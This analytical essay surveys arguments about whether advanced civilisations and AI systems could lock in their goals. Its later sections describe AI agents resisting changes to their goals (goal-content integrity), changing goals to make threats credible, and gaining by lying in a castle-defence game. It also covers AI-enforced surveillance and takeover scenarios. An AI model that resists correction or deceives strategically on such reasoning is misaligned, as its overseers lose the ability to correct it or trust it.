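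In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use such staff to preserve a constitution. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, and then build every police and military AI to obey the constitution and accept the AGI's rulings in disputes. It would store copies of the original AGI in several places and occasionally start one up to check that the working systems, which would have kept learning, still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means rather than leaving it to the Supreme Court. Two countries could permanently enforce a treaty in much the same way, if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do.

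Error correction protects only against faults in storing and processing data, so the working systems also need checking for changes of goals that result from learning something new. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storage and defence against outside threats solid, but are somewhat less certain that AI systems could be made to share a goal and keep it. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

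### A power without rivals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an institution that wants to stay in power and can produce as many loyal AI systems as it needs. They assume it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, because an institution with perfectly loyal staff could still lose a war. It would not need its opponents' labour, so they could not harm it by refusing to work. They would have to take harmful action, which the institution could watch for.

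In the extreme case, it could assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that renting as much computing power as a human brain probably uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people day and night would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, and AGI could make the world much richer. A 100-fold fall in price would reduce the cost to $7 trillion a year.

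They think this would be far more surveillance than necessary. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space. They are most uncertain about computer security, since a single hack might do more damage in a world where one power runs everything. They also point out that people who could not overthrow such an institution might still be able to change it by voting, if its founders had allowed for that.

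The argument is much more about how a dominant power could stay dominant than about how it would become dominant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider agreement between existing powers a bigger obstacle than cost. AI might make agreement easier, because countries that did not trust each other could jointly build a system to enforce a compromise that none of them could later break.

### How long goals could last

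Natural hazards would eventually destroy an institution that wasn't well prepared, even if it had no human rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If that rate never changed, a civilisation would last a million years on average and have a 37% chance of surviving that long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AI systems to do much better than humans, because they would not catch diseases and could use nuclear power if dust from an asteroid impact or volcano blocked out the sun. In one to two billion years the changing sun will probably kill all complex life on Earth, so to last longer, an institution would probably have to move to other solar systems.

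They are most confident that a civilisation could keep its goals for millions of years on Earth, because it would not need to make any progress. If it gave up economic growth, new technology and philosophy, it would rarely face a situation that its founders had not considered. This makes the claim easier to believe, but fewer people would want to live in such a civilisation. The lack of progress could also eventually be fatal, since a civilisation that stopped inventing too soon might be unable to leave Earth when it had to.

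They are less sure about trillions of years. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for that long, and they say the arguments support a probability of at least 20% that this is feasible. The chance that anyone will do it could be much lower.

The main exception is an encounter with an alien civilisation, which might be stronger than ours. The models that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite suggest that such an encounter is probably billions of years away. Even then, aliens might be unable to change anything if settled territory was easy enough to defend. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have cut off each small cluster of galaxies from the rest, and an institution that controlled a whole cluster would never meet outsiders again. It would still eventually run out of usable energy, and an unforeseen physical event might end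 it sooner.

They also acknowledge that moral reflection might lead everyone to similar conclusions, however different their values were at first. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve many different goals for long.

### Why stable states might be common

Goals might also become fixed even if very few people try to fix them. Like Tomasik's golf ball, a civilisation with a constant yearly chance of entering a stable state will eventually enter one, and if it rarely leaves, it will spend most of its time there.

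As an illustration, suppose a civilisation has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of entering a stable state and, once in one, a 1 in a million chance each year of leaving it. Its periods of change would last 10,000 years on average and its stable periods a million years. In the long run, it would spend 1,000,000 ÷ 1,010,000, or about 99%, of its time in stable states.

The civilisation would probably preserve goals other than today's. If goals have a half-life of 500 years, the yearly chance of losing them is about 0.14%, and the chance that they are locked in before they change is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.14), or about 7%. The civilisation would also go through about 1,000 stable periods in a billion years, perhaps with different goals in each, so it could have fixed goals nearly all the time without keeping any of them for the full billion years.

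Karnofsky gives a reason to expect societies to enter stable states eventually. A society that opposes lock-in has to keep preventing it indefinitely, while people who favour it might need only a few years in power to make it permanent. But the yearly chance of entering a stable state could fall over time. If it started at 1 in 10,000 and halved every 1,000 years, a civilisation would have only about a 13% chance of ever entering one.

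Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that if stable states ever became permanently very unlikely, that would suggest the society had already stabilised something about itself, perhaps a constitution that permanently prevented any group from fixing everyone's goals. Karnofsky calls this kind of future "true dynamism". He contrasts it with a future in which governments lock in whatever they choose and one in which competition has predictable results. Goals could keep changing for ever under such a constitution, so the argument is better evidence that some feature of a civilisation will become fixed than that its goals will.

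One participant in the discussion *Surely “lock-in” implies stability and persistence?* similarly says that a large interstellar civilisation might tend to survive once it existed, while its healthy norms and institutions did not. It might then shift unpredictably between good and bad states for as long as it lasted.

### MacAskill's mechanisms

MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves wildly at first but always settles into a slot. The ball settles because friction slows it, so the comparison works only if something will slow social change. He suggests several developments that might do this, besides the AI-enforced constitutions described above.

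Some advanced technologies would give people more control over the future. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, or train an AGI to imitate it closely, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People will also be able to design new minds. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who designed all his subjects to support him would not need to watch them. Even a society without a dictator might give every new mind its current moral views, and so lose whatever moral progress comes from new generations forming their own.

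People might also modify themselves. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to any future evidence, and others might make their political loyalties permanent under pressure from friends.

Developments other than technological maturity and a single dominant power would also reduce disruption. MacAskill mentions better forecasting, which would help leaders avoid mistakes. A world dictator would never have to hear an opposing view, though he could still choose to reflect or give up power. If defending territory became much easier than conquering it, the first owners of each star system might keep it indefinitely.

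Karnofsky adds that if people stopped dying and a region was already full, no new generation would replace the old one. Governments might also have fewer improvements left to make, and so less reason to change things.

Long lives and secure borders would keep the same people in power, but those people could still change their goals. Designing minds, modifying them and using AI to enforce a constitution would affect goals more directly. People who stayed in power would also have more time to use these methods and less reason to fear that someone else would undo the results.

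The power to design and edit minds might instead speed up drift. Tomasik expects easier editing to do this unless people work hard to prevent it. MacAskill's account suggests a reply, that people won't want to reverse some changes once they have made them. For example, someone who chooses to obey a religious teacher, and to keep wanting to obey him, has no wish to undo the choice. People who keep changing may eventually make a choice like this, and then they stop changing.

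Suppose that each year one person in 1,000 made such a choice. In a population that never died, 63% would have done so after 1,000 years and more than 99% after 5,000. This assumes that nobody else can edit these people's minds, and that people who remain flexible do not multiply faster or take over the others' resources. Even if everyone's goals became fixed, influence drift could still change the society's overall goals.

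### From 10 years to a million

The idea of lock-in escape velocity implies that a regime would not need all this technology at the start. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. A regime that kept doubling the period would secure its power for a million years in 17 stages.

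The regime's chance of success would depend heavily on how safe each stage was. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it would have only a 17% chance of surviving all 17 stages. With a 99% chance at each stage, the overall chance would be 84%. To last for ever, the regime would have to become safer from one stage to the next, because even a small constant risk would eventually end it.

MacAskill thinks the process could already have begun. The founders of the United States put liberal values in a constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the United States were first to build superintelligent AI, and AI then enforced institutions based on those values, the founders might have influenced the very long-term future in roughly the direction they wanted.

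He gives few precise probabilities, but he considers it "reasonably likely" that a single dominant power will arise in the decades after AGI. In August 2025, he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also thinks advanced AI would more likely than not lead to explosive technological and industrial growth, which could bring many of these developments within years or decades of each other.

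His most general estimate is that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The same reduction could come from either a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything or a certainty that it settles a third of what is uncertain, so the figure is not his probability of lock-in. He offers it as his own view, and it is only as reliable as his judgement about how likely these developments are.

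MacAskill also doubts that extinction should be treated as a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50%. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space. If these replacement civilisations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears. People who still think extinction matters must then believe that human civilisation would be better than its replacements, but sceptics say nobody can make such judgements of quality about the far future.

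### What lasting goals might cost

An institution might be able to preserve its goals but find that it would have to give up too much to do so. A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* pointed out that if the only way to lock in goals sacrificed 99% of the universe's potential value, this loss would matter more than the technological feasibility of lock-in. Another reader suggested that even a singleton might accept some risk of drift in return for ten times as much effective storage. The sacrifice could be especially large for an institution that had to give up science and philosophy to keep its goals.

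But it might also be quite low. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that values might stabilise without much deliberate effort if people stopped dying, had invented all major technologies and could easily align AI with any goal. AI systems would also have to be equally good at gaining power and resources whatever their ultimate goals. They call this combination "not very unlikely".

The condition about power and resources would remove most of the competitive advantage that some goals have over others. If it does not hold, groups that change their goals may defeat groups that keep them. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, one of its authors conceded that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. He also thought there was a non-trivial chance that one power would become dominant, or that several would make a lasting agreement or find attack too difficult to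 be worth it. He believed this largely because these outcomes sounded plausible and he had not heard a strong argument for any particular alternative. Karnofsky regards competition between societies as the cause of change that technology seems least likely to remove.

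## The case that competition will decide which goals survive

Competition can change a civilisation's goals even if everyone in it keeps theirs. In an invented example, two groups have perfectly stable goals. The smaller one starts with 1% of all resources, and its resources grow 0.1% a year faster than the larger one's. The ratio between them starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.001 each year, so the groups are equal when

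1.001^t = 99, which gives t = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.001 ≈ 4,600 years.

After another 4,600 years, the group that began with 1% has 99%. Nobody has changed their mind, but the civilisation now pursues goals that hardly anyone in it held at the start.

In Hanson's influence drift, power shifts by luck, but here anyone who knew the growth rates could predict the winner. A group's starting size matters much less than the difference in growth. A group that began with a millionth of all resources would need about 13,800 years to reach half, only three times as long as one that began with 1%. These figures for a group that starts with 1% show the effect of the difference in growth.

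| Yearly growth advantage | Time to reach half | Share after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 years | over 99% | practically all | practically all |
| 0.1% | 4,600 years | 2.7% | over 99% | practically all |
| 0.001% | 460,000 years | 1.0% | 1.1% | over 99% |

A group can fall behind by spending money on what it cares about. If resources earn 5% a year, a group that reinvests everything grows by 5%, while one that spends 2% of its income on art or on looking after animals grows by 4.9%. Some goals help their holders grow, since people who love their children or keep their promises may do better than people who don't. But a group that cared only about growing would never have to give up growth to pursue its goal.

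### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could still be good. Elections and markets that people set up on purpose do not make a future evolutionary, nor does a compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied.

Assadi's main historical example is farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers. They were worse nourished and had more diseases, but there were more of them, so they tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. Assadi thinks most people would probably have rejected this given the choice, but Stone Age societies had no way of deciding together. The example is strong evidence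 that competition can change how people live, but weaker evidence that it changes what they value for its own sake, since farmers presumably went on caring about their families and their health.

Assadi describes two ways competition could shape the far future. First, if technology eventually stopped changing, the practices that worked best would have time to displace the others, and no later invention would make them obsolete. Competition would then produce lasting goals rather than endless change. Second, competition could change what decision-makers want, and if they later gained full control of the future, they would act on those changed values.

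Digital minds might change especially fast, because their owners could copy the best workers and modify the rest. Assadi cites Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), among other works, for the idea that such minds would evolve to be better at their jobs. The minds might come to enjoy work more, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. He takes an extreme case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, in which digital minds lose consciousness altogether because it does not help them compete, after which the economy could keep growing with nobody left to enjoy it.

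Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. *The Selfish Machine* replies that AI development is more like domestication than natural selection, because intelligent agents with foresight direct it. Dog breeders, for instance, can breed for tameness. This is a good reason not to assume that AI systems will be selfish, but AI developers may be competing too. Early farmers chose which plants and animals to breed, but nobody chose the spread of farming, and competition between developers could likewise have results that none of them chose.

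Competition seems fairly weak today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and they might be richer if they relaxed the rules. Assadi accepts that such disadvantageous practices are common but gives two reasons why this may not last. First, people can afford these practices because they live far above subsistence, but if economic growth ended and populations kept rising, they might have little to spare. Second, technology now changes so quickly that the best institutions for one period don't have time to spread before the next begins. The first reason applies only if economic growth slows and nobody limits population growth, and the second only if invention slows. They therefore support a forecast about the distant future much better than one about this century.

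### Three ways to escape competition

Assadi considers three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people do not want. Independent powers could agree among themselves to avoid such practices. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their competitors. He argues that if all three are absent, it is hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future. For anyone who accepts this,

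P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

He gives no figures. With invented probabilities of 60%, 70% and 50%, the product is 21%. If there is also a 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, the product falls to about 17%. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and fail to restrain competition. It could also be lower, because competition might sometimes lead to an outcome people like, rather than one almost nobody would have chosen.

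Somebody who was 80% confident of each condition, even after the others had failed, would put the chance of them all failing at only 0.8%. But it would be a mistake to estimate those confidence levels by considering each condition separately. Powers that have failed to form a world government may well have failed because they are bad at reaching agreements, which would also make them less likely to coordinate in some other way.

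A world government could arise by consent or by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That would need a larger acceleration than Britain's, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15% to about 75%. Even with 95% of world output, a country could face resistance from much poorer states if they had nuclear weapons. A world government would also have to last. One that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time that the Earth can support life.

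People sometimes solve such problems without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day. They enforced the system themselves. Rival states find this harder, because they may have no way to commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. They could divide the territory 60:40 and avoid the war, but the stronger country might then use its larger share to demand more.

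Rivals could build a machine together to enforce their agreement, but each would have to trust the software. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard this can be. Contestants wrote code for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The code had to look honest to expert judges but let a country pass off other objects as warheads, and the winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material. Assadi therefore doubts that anyone should be extremely confident that AI systems will coordinate easily by showing each other their code. Large machine-learning systems may not understand their own code much better than people understand their brains.

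His example of a strong defensive advantage is the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the continents, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach the most isolated islands. The islanders could therefore keep a way of life that would have lost in open competition. Because this protection came from other people's lack of technology, it is unclear whether advanced technology would create similar protection or remove it.

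### Selection at the frontier

Selection might be strongest in space settlement. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of settlement spreading outwards. A probe, or "seed", lands at an "oasis" such as a star system and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Whoever arrives first gets the oasis, because it would be very hard to enforce an earlier claim against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. He assumes that settlers' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that settlement continues long enough for selection to determine who is at the frontier.

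Let R be the resources a colony has gathered by the time it launches, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. The average number of seeds that survive is

G = R ÷ (C × A).

As an invented example, suppose one seed in 1,000 survives. A colony that waits until it has the resources for 2,000 seeds founds two new colonies on average. If it launched as soon as it had the resources for 1,000, it would found only one on average, but its descendants would get ahead of those of colonies that waited. Whenever G is above 1 at the frontier, some settlers can launch sooner in this way, have fewer descendants, and become the new frontier. The process stops when G is exactly 1, which means each colony has just one successor on average, however many seeds it launches.

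Settlers at that point have nothing to spare. If a colony spent a tenth of its resources on something else and launched on the usual schedule, G would be 0.9. If its descendants did the same, after 50 generations their number at the frontier would have fallen to about 0.5% of its original level. They could wait to gather more resources before each launch, but then they would fall behind.

Hanson concludes that settlers at the frontier would come to value mainly whatever kept them there. Settlers who fell behind but kept the same values would chase the frontier rather than build a lasting civilisation. He compares the settlers to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. They might not use resources that could not support fast growth, such as much of the mass of stars. A region they had passed through could therefore look as empty as ours, so the absence of visible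 aliens does not count strongly against his model.

Most of the settled universe would eventually be far behind the frontier, however, where the model's predictions are less certain. Hanson assumes that technology does not change and mostly omits slower settlers with different values, who might use what the first wave left behind. He also leaves for later work whether colonies behind the frontier would make agreements, respect property rights or gradually change their values. If his assumptions hold, fast expanders would win the race to claim new star systems, but they could lose control of those systems or come to want different things long afterwards.

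### Expanding first and pursuing goals later

Selection at the frontier depends on what settlers do, whatever their reasons. Settlers who want to create as many happy lives as possible have good reason to expand quickly, because they can use every star system they claim. They could expand at nearly full speed until nothing was left to reach, and only then start creating happy lives. Assadi discusses this strategy, and the earliest version of the argument he knows of is Carl Shulman's, from 2012.

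The strategy could have very little effect on a seed's speed. A seed would need a huge store of information to navigate and build a colony, so instructions about what to do after the race would add little to its weight. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, then after 10 billion light-years it would be 0.01 light-years behind a rival without them, or about four days at nearly the speed of light. Chance differences, such as how far apart the stars happened to be, would matter far more. The expansion of our universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race would end before this handicap could decide it, as it eventually would in an endless universe.

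If this is right, merely having a goal hardly puts a group at a disadvantage, but acting on it too early does. The group that spends 2% of its income on art could keep pace with its rivals without giving up its love of art if it saved that money until the competition was over.

This would take extraordinary patience. The settlers might have to wait billions of years, and their goals would have to survive the wait and any copying errors. Engineers might be able to build such patience into machines, but Assadi is unsure whether people would give up present consumption for benefits so far in the future. The settlers would also need resources left to use. If staying in the race meant burning most of the resources in each star system for a little more speed, they would win a lot of territory but few resources. They could stop burning resources as unclaimed systems ran out, since extra speed would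 then bring them little. They would also have to defend their territory against rivals who had never stopped investing in conquest.

Some goals cannot be postponed. A group that wants to leave other planets untouched fails as soon as it joins the race to settle them, and a group that wants to treat its workers well has to do so while it is still competing. Competition would therefore still favour some goals over others, but any goal that its holders could postpone could survive. That includes many goals besides expansion for its own sake.

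### Owners of machine labour

In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that influence may become more stable once machines can do human work. He gives several reasons why the distribution of wealth 1,000 years ago had little predictable effect on today's world. People's heirs have different values. Most of the world's output goes to wages, so a person who owns 1% of all capital receives only about 0.3% of output from it. If a single owner's income became very large, governments would probably tax or confiscate much of it.

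Machine labour would remove most of these obstacles. A person who owned 1% of the machines in a fully automated economy would receive about 1% of output. She could reinvest it in more machines, which might share her values much more closely than children or employees do. If machines had equal political representation and 1% of them shared her values, Christiano sees no particular reason to expect politics to make those values rarer. He calls the result a "crystallization of influence". He thinks this simple model has a good chance of describing a world with human-level machine intelligence, but Tomasik quotes him as saying that he doesn't think his claim is "too likely to be true".

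Her share stays at 1% only if she reinvests as much as other owners and earns the same return. If she spends more on her goals than they do, her share shrinks just as the art lovers' does. Christiano's argument therefore describes what happens when the growth rates are equal more than it answers the growth calculation.

Tomasik replies that returns will not be equal in practice, because some investors will back the next Google and others the next Pets.com, an online shop that soon failed. Christiano accepts this and says he claims only that shares are constant in expectation. But a share that is constant in expectation can still change completely. If fair coin tosses keep moving power between two groups, one group eventually ends up with all of it.

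A constant expected share can make a value worth promoting today, but a civilisation keeps its goals only if the mix of goals that people actually act on stays roughly the same. Owners could keep that mix the same if they all invested in the whole world economy. Tomasik doubts that they all would, and some advantages are hard to share this way. Investors have to find a very young company before they can buy into it, and people who were at college with a future president gain influence that nobody else can buy.

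Wars and revolutions could cause much larger changes. Christiano points out that if a disaster destroyed half of all owners at random, each owner's expected share would not change. Tomasik answers that losses in war are not random, because people with similar values tend to live near one another. Germany, for example, suffered great losses in the Second World War partly because of its government's atrocious values. A machine economy might also survive a revolution in which its owners lost everything, since the upheaval would not necessarily destroy the technology that made machine labour possible. Napoleon controlled much of Europe after the French Revolution, and the Soviet Union became a superpower after the Russian one.

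Coalitions are a more serious problem for Christiano's argument, because they can change expected shares as well as actual ones. He concedes that if 10% of people held some value, everybody else might combine to stamp it out. Tomasik thinks taxing the rich is already a case of the many combining to reduce the share of the few. Others might combine against a group or join it, as states do with a rising power. An observer who could not tell which would happen might still estimate that a value with 10% of all power had an expected future share of 10%. But that estimate would reflect her ignorance of the coalitions, and somebody who understood them better would give a different one.

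### Whether distant settlers would stay alike

Distance could protect settlers from one another, but it would also prevent any central authority from keeping them alike. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a colony on one side would wait about 200,000 years for a reply from the other. By the time a government could correct a change in a colony's goals, the colony might have founded thousands of others.

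But colonies can share goals without communicating. Two digital minds that begin as exact copies and protect their goals perfectly will have the same goals a million years later, no matter how different their experiences have been. Distance only removes a way of correcting changes that have other causes, such as imperfect copying, learning or deliberate editing by a colony's leaders.

Identical settlers could still come into conflict if each wanted its own colony to be as large as possible, just as copies of a founder could if each wanted its own happiness. A civilisation that wanted its settlers to cooperate would therefore have to give them goals that were not about themselves and make those goals hard to change.

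The length of each journey affects how much selection can occur. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, notes that Hanson's settlers make short journeys, so competition can act over many generations. With long-range settlement there are only a few. Suppose one seed in a million has a variation that gives it 1% more successors in each generation. Such seeds would make up half the total after about 1,400 generations. Settlers who crossed the galaxy in steps of 10 light-years would go through 10,000 generations, which is more than enough. If the home system launched seeds directly to every destination, there would be only one generation of settlers, and the variation would remain rare.

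But the long-range model in *Space races* is not designed to maximise speed, and competition within a civilisation might lead to a different strategy. Launching everything from home can limit selection only if no impatient group can gain by spreading faster in some other way.

Authors also disagree about how dangerous a settled universe would be. An article in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and the theory of international relations to argue that spreading into space might make human extinction more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture Hobbesian (a war of all against all) and largely flawed. Whether goals would survive depends largely on whether one colony could destroy another across several light-years before the other could respond. If it could, even peaceful colonies might have to put defence ahead of all their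 other goals.

*Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they coordinated little, selection would determine which kinds of settlers there were, as it does among animals. The best time to coordinate would be before the first ships left, when a civilisation could give every ship the same rules about claiming and defending territory. Once independent groups had launched ships at close to the speed of light, nobody could catch them to change the rules.

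### Cost, defence and timing

The more a goal slows its holders' growth, the sooner competition will remove it, but growth may end before small differences matter. A group that starts with 1% of an economy and has a growth advantage of 0.1% a year would take about 4,600 years to reach half. An economy that grew by 5% a year for that long would end up about 10^97 times its original size, while the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms, so growth that fast would have to end long before then. If it lasted 1,000 years, the group would reach only 2.7%. Small differences could matter much more if overall growth were slow, because it could then continue for far longer.

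Once every resource has an owner, a group can expand only by taking resources from other groups or persuading them to hand some over. If defence is much easier than attack, the existing shares may last, and each group can pursue its own goals even if it isn't the most efficient. If attack is much easier, one group may conquer the rest and become a singleton, which would end the competition. Competition would probably last longest between these extremes, where groups can win territory from one another but none can win everything. They would then have to keep putting resources into weapons and growth, and any goal that got in the way would remain a disadvantage.

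A singleton or a binding agreement could stop the competition at any point, but it would not restore goals that had already been displaced. Suppose growth is slow enough for the competition to continue, and the group with the 0.1% advantage again starts with 1% of all resources. If everyone agrees to freeze their shares after 1,000 years, the slower-growing majority still has 97%. If they wait 4,600 years, it has half. After 9,200 years it has 1%, so the agreement mostly protects its rivals' goals.

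## Whether a civilisation able to fix its goals would choose to

A civilisation that could fix its goals might choose not to. One well-known argument implies that this choice would usually be irrational, because an agent whose goals change will stop pursuing what it now wants. The argument was developed for single agents, mainly AI systems, and is harder to apply to a society whose members want different things.

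### Why rational agents would protect their goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters it to enjoy burning them. Afterwards it would destroy the books it used to collect. Before the alteration, the agent would regard this outcome as terrible, so it has good reason to protect itself from the arsonist.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the aim of keeping one's current goals "goal-content integrity". Bostrom expects agents with completely different ultimate goals to share this aim and several others, because these aims would help them achieve almost any goal. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.

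The argument assumes that an agent cares about the future, can influence its future goals, will act on those goals once it has them, and judges its options by its present goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates the last assumption with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which considers switching to thumbtacks. Because the machine still has its original goal when it decides, it compares the options by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping the goal nearly always leads to more.

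Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might want to have different goals, as a selfish person might want to become compassionate. Storing its goals might take up a lot of resources. Or other agents might treat it better if its goals were different. Bostrom allows similar exceptions. In each case the agent judges the change by its present goals, so it endorses the change rather than drifting into it.

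The conclusion does not depend on the agent having an odd goal such as making paperclips. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents whose basic desires are chosen at random, and finds that rationality biases them towards preserving those desires. Other considerations can still outweigh this bias.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because it never fails to take the required means to a goal it still has.

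In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. She has failed by the standard of her old goal, but she no longer had that goal when she refused the cake.

In *Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Raz sets out the related view that people can avoid a mismatch between their ends and their means by either taking the means or giving up the end. For example, somebody who intends to run a marathon but never trains could start training or stop intending to run.

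A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replied with a simplified version of another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. The critic argues that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that her decision will prevent one.

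Southan and his co-authors anticipated this objection. They accept that depriving oneself of the means to a goal is normally irrational, but make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal by the time it fails. The critic answers that not taking the necessary means is irrational, whenever the failure comes.

Whether Marian should press the button seems to depend on what she wants. Suppose she could instead pay a painter on the first day to finish the job. If she wants the wall to be blue whatever she thinks tomorrow, she has a reason to pay him and the same reason to press the button. If she only wants to paint for as long as she enjoys it, she has no reason to do either.

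Another participant expressed this difference mathematically. Let V₀(sₜ) be how good the state of the world on day t is according to the agent's values today, and Vₜ(sₜ) be how good it is according to the agent's values on day t. One kind of agent maximises the expected sum of V₀(sₜ), and another maximises the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ).

Suppose a machine that values paperclips can make 10 of them a day for 100 days. After the first day, it can switch to valuing cakes, which it can make at 20 a day. Each item scores one point on a day when the relevant values favour it.

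| How the machine judges its options | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| By today's values | 1,000 | 10 |
| By the values it has each day | 1,000 | 1,990 |
| By today's output only | 10 | 10 |

A machine that judges the future by today's values protects its goal. If it instead judges each day by the values it holds that day, it gives up its goal, and would do better still to adopt one that takes no effort. A machine that looks only at today's output is indifferent to whether its goal changes. Several readers thought the timing argument applied only to agents as short-sighted as this last machine. Southan replied that the argument did not depend on how far ahead an agent looked, since an agent could foresee that its present goal would fail and regard that as irrelevant once it no longer had the goal.

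He does accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he does not predict that agents will abandon their goals. He also finds it plausible that AI systems will be built to have preferences that protect themselves, as many human preferences do. But he objects that this would be a fact about those systems, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis should hold for any rational agent.

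The timing problem therefore shows, at most, that having a goal does not by itself commit an agent to keeping it. It gives little reason to expect a civilisation to let its goals change. The campaigner who protects animals by law wants them to be safe even if she later stops caring about them, so she has an ordinary reason to prevent that change. Someone who plans to have curry tomorrow does not want to be made to eat it if by then she would rather have soup. A civilisation probably has goals of both kinds, and the argument for protecting goals applies only to goals like the campaigner's.

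### Gaining by changing goals

Agents that care about the future regardless of what they later want may still do better by changing their goals. Miller and his co-authors describe a game in which a woman called Alice chooses whether to be nice or mean, and an AI then decides whether to reward her. The AI would gain by promising to reward her for being nice, but once she has been nice, it has no reason to keep the promise.

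Suppose the AI cares only about paperclips and can make 100 if Alice is nice and 50 if she is mean (again, invented numbers). Rewarding her would leave it with 20 fewer. Alice expects it to keep all 100 if she is nice, so she is mean and it makes 50. If it visibly changes its goals so that it hates breaking promises, she can trust it to reward her, so she is nice and it ends up with 80. The new goals are therefore better than the old ones even for somebody who cares only about paperclips.

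Miller and colleagues think an agent could gain in similar ways from making its threats believable, resisting blackmail or bargaining harder. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents would get nothing.

An agent might also gain a reputation for honesty by repeatedly keeping its promises, without changing its goals. But this works less well for agents that can rewrite themselves. After breaking a promise, such an agent could make itself honest and regain trust, so it has less to lose by cheating.

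Complete honesty can also be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if it cannot tell which it faces, it will only raid the fields. An AI that can never lie will announce when its castle is strong, so the attacker will take silence as a sign of weakness. With illustrative losses of 100 for destruction and 20 for a raid, the honest AI loses 50 on average. An AI known to be capable of lying loses only 20, because the attacker cannot believe anything it says. An agent would therefore want to choose carefully which of its goals to change.

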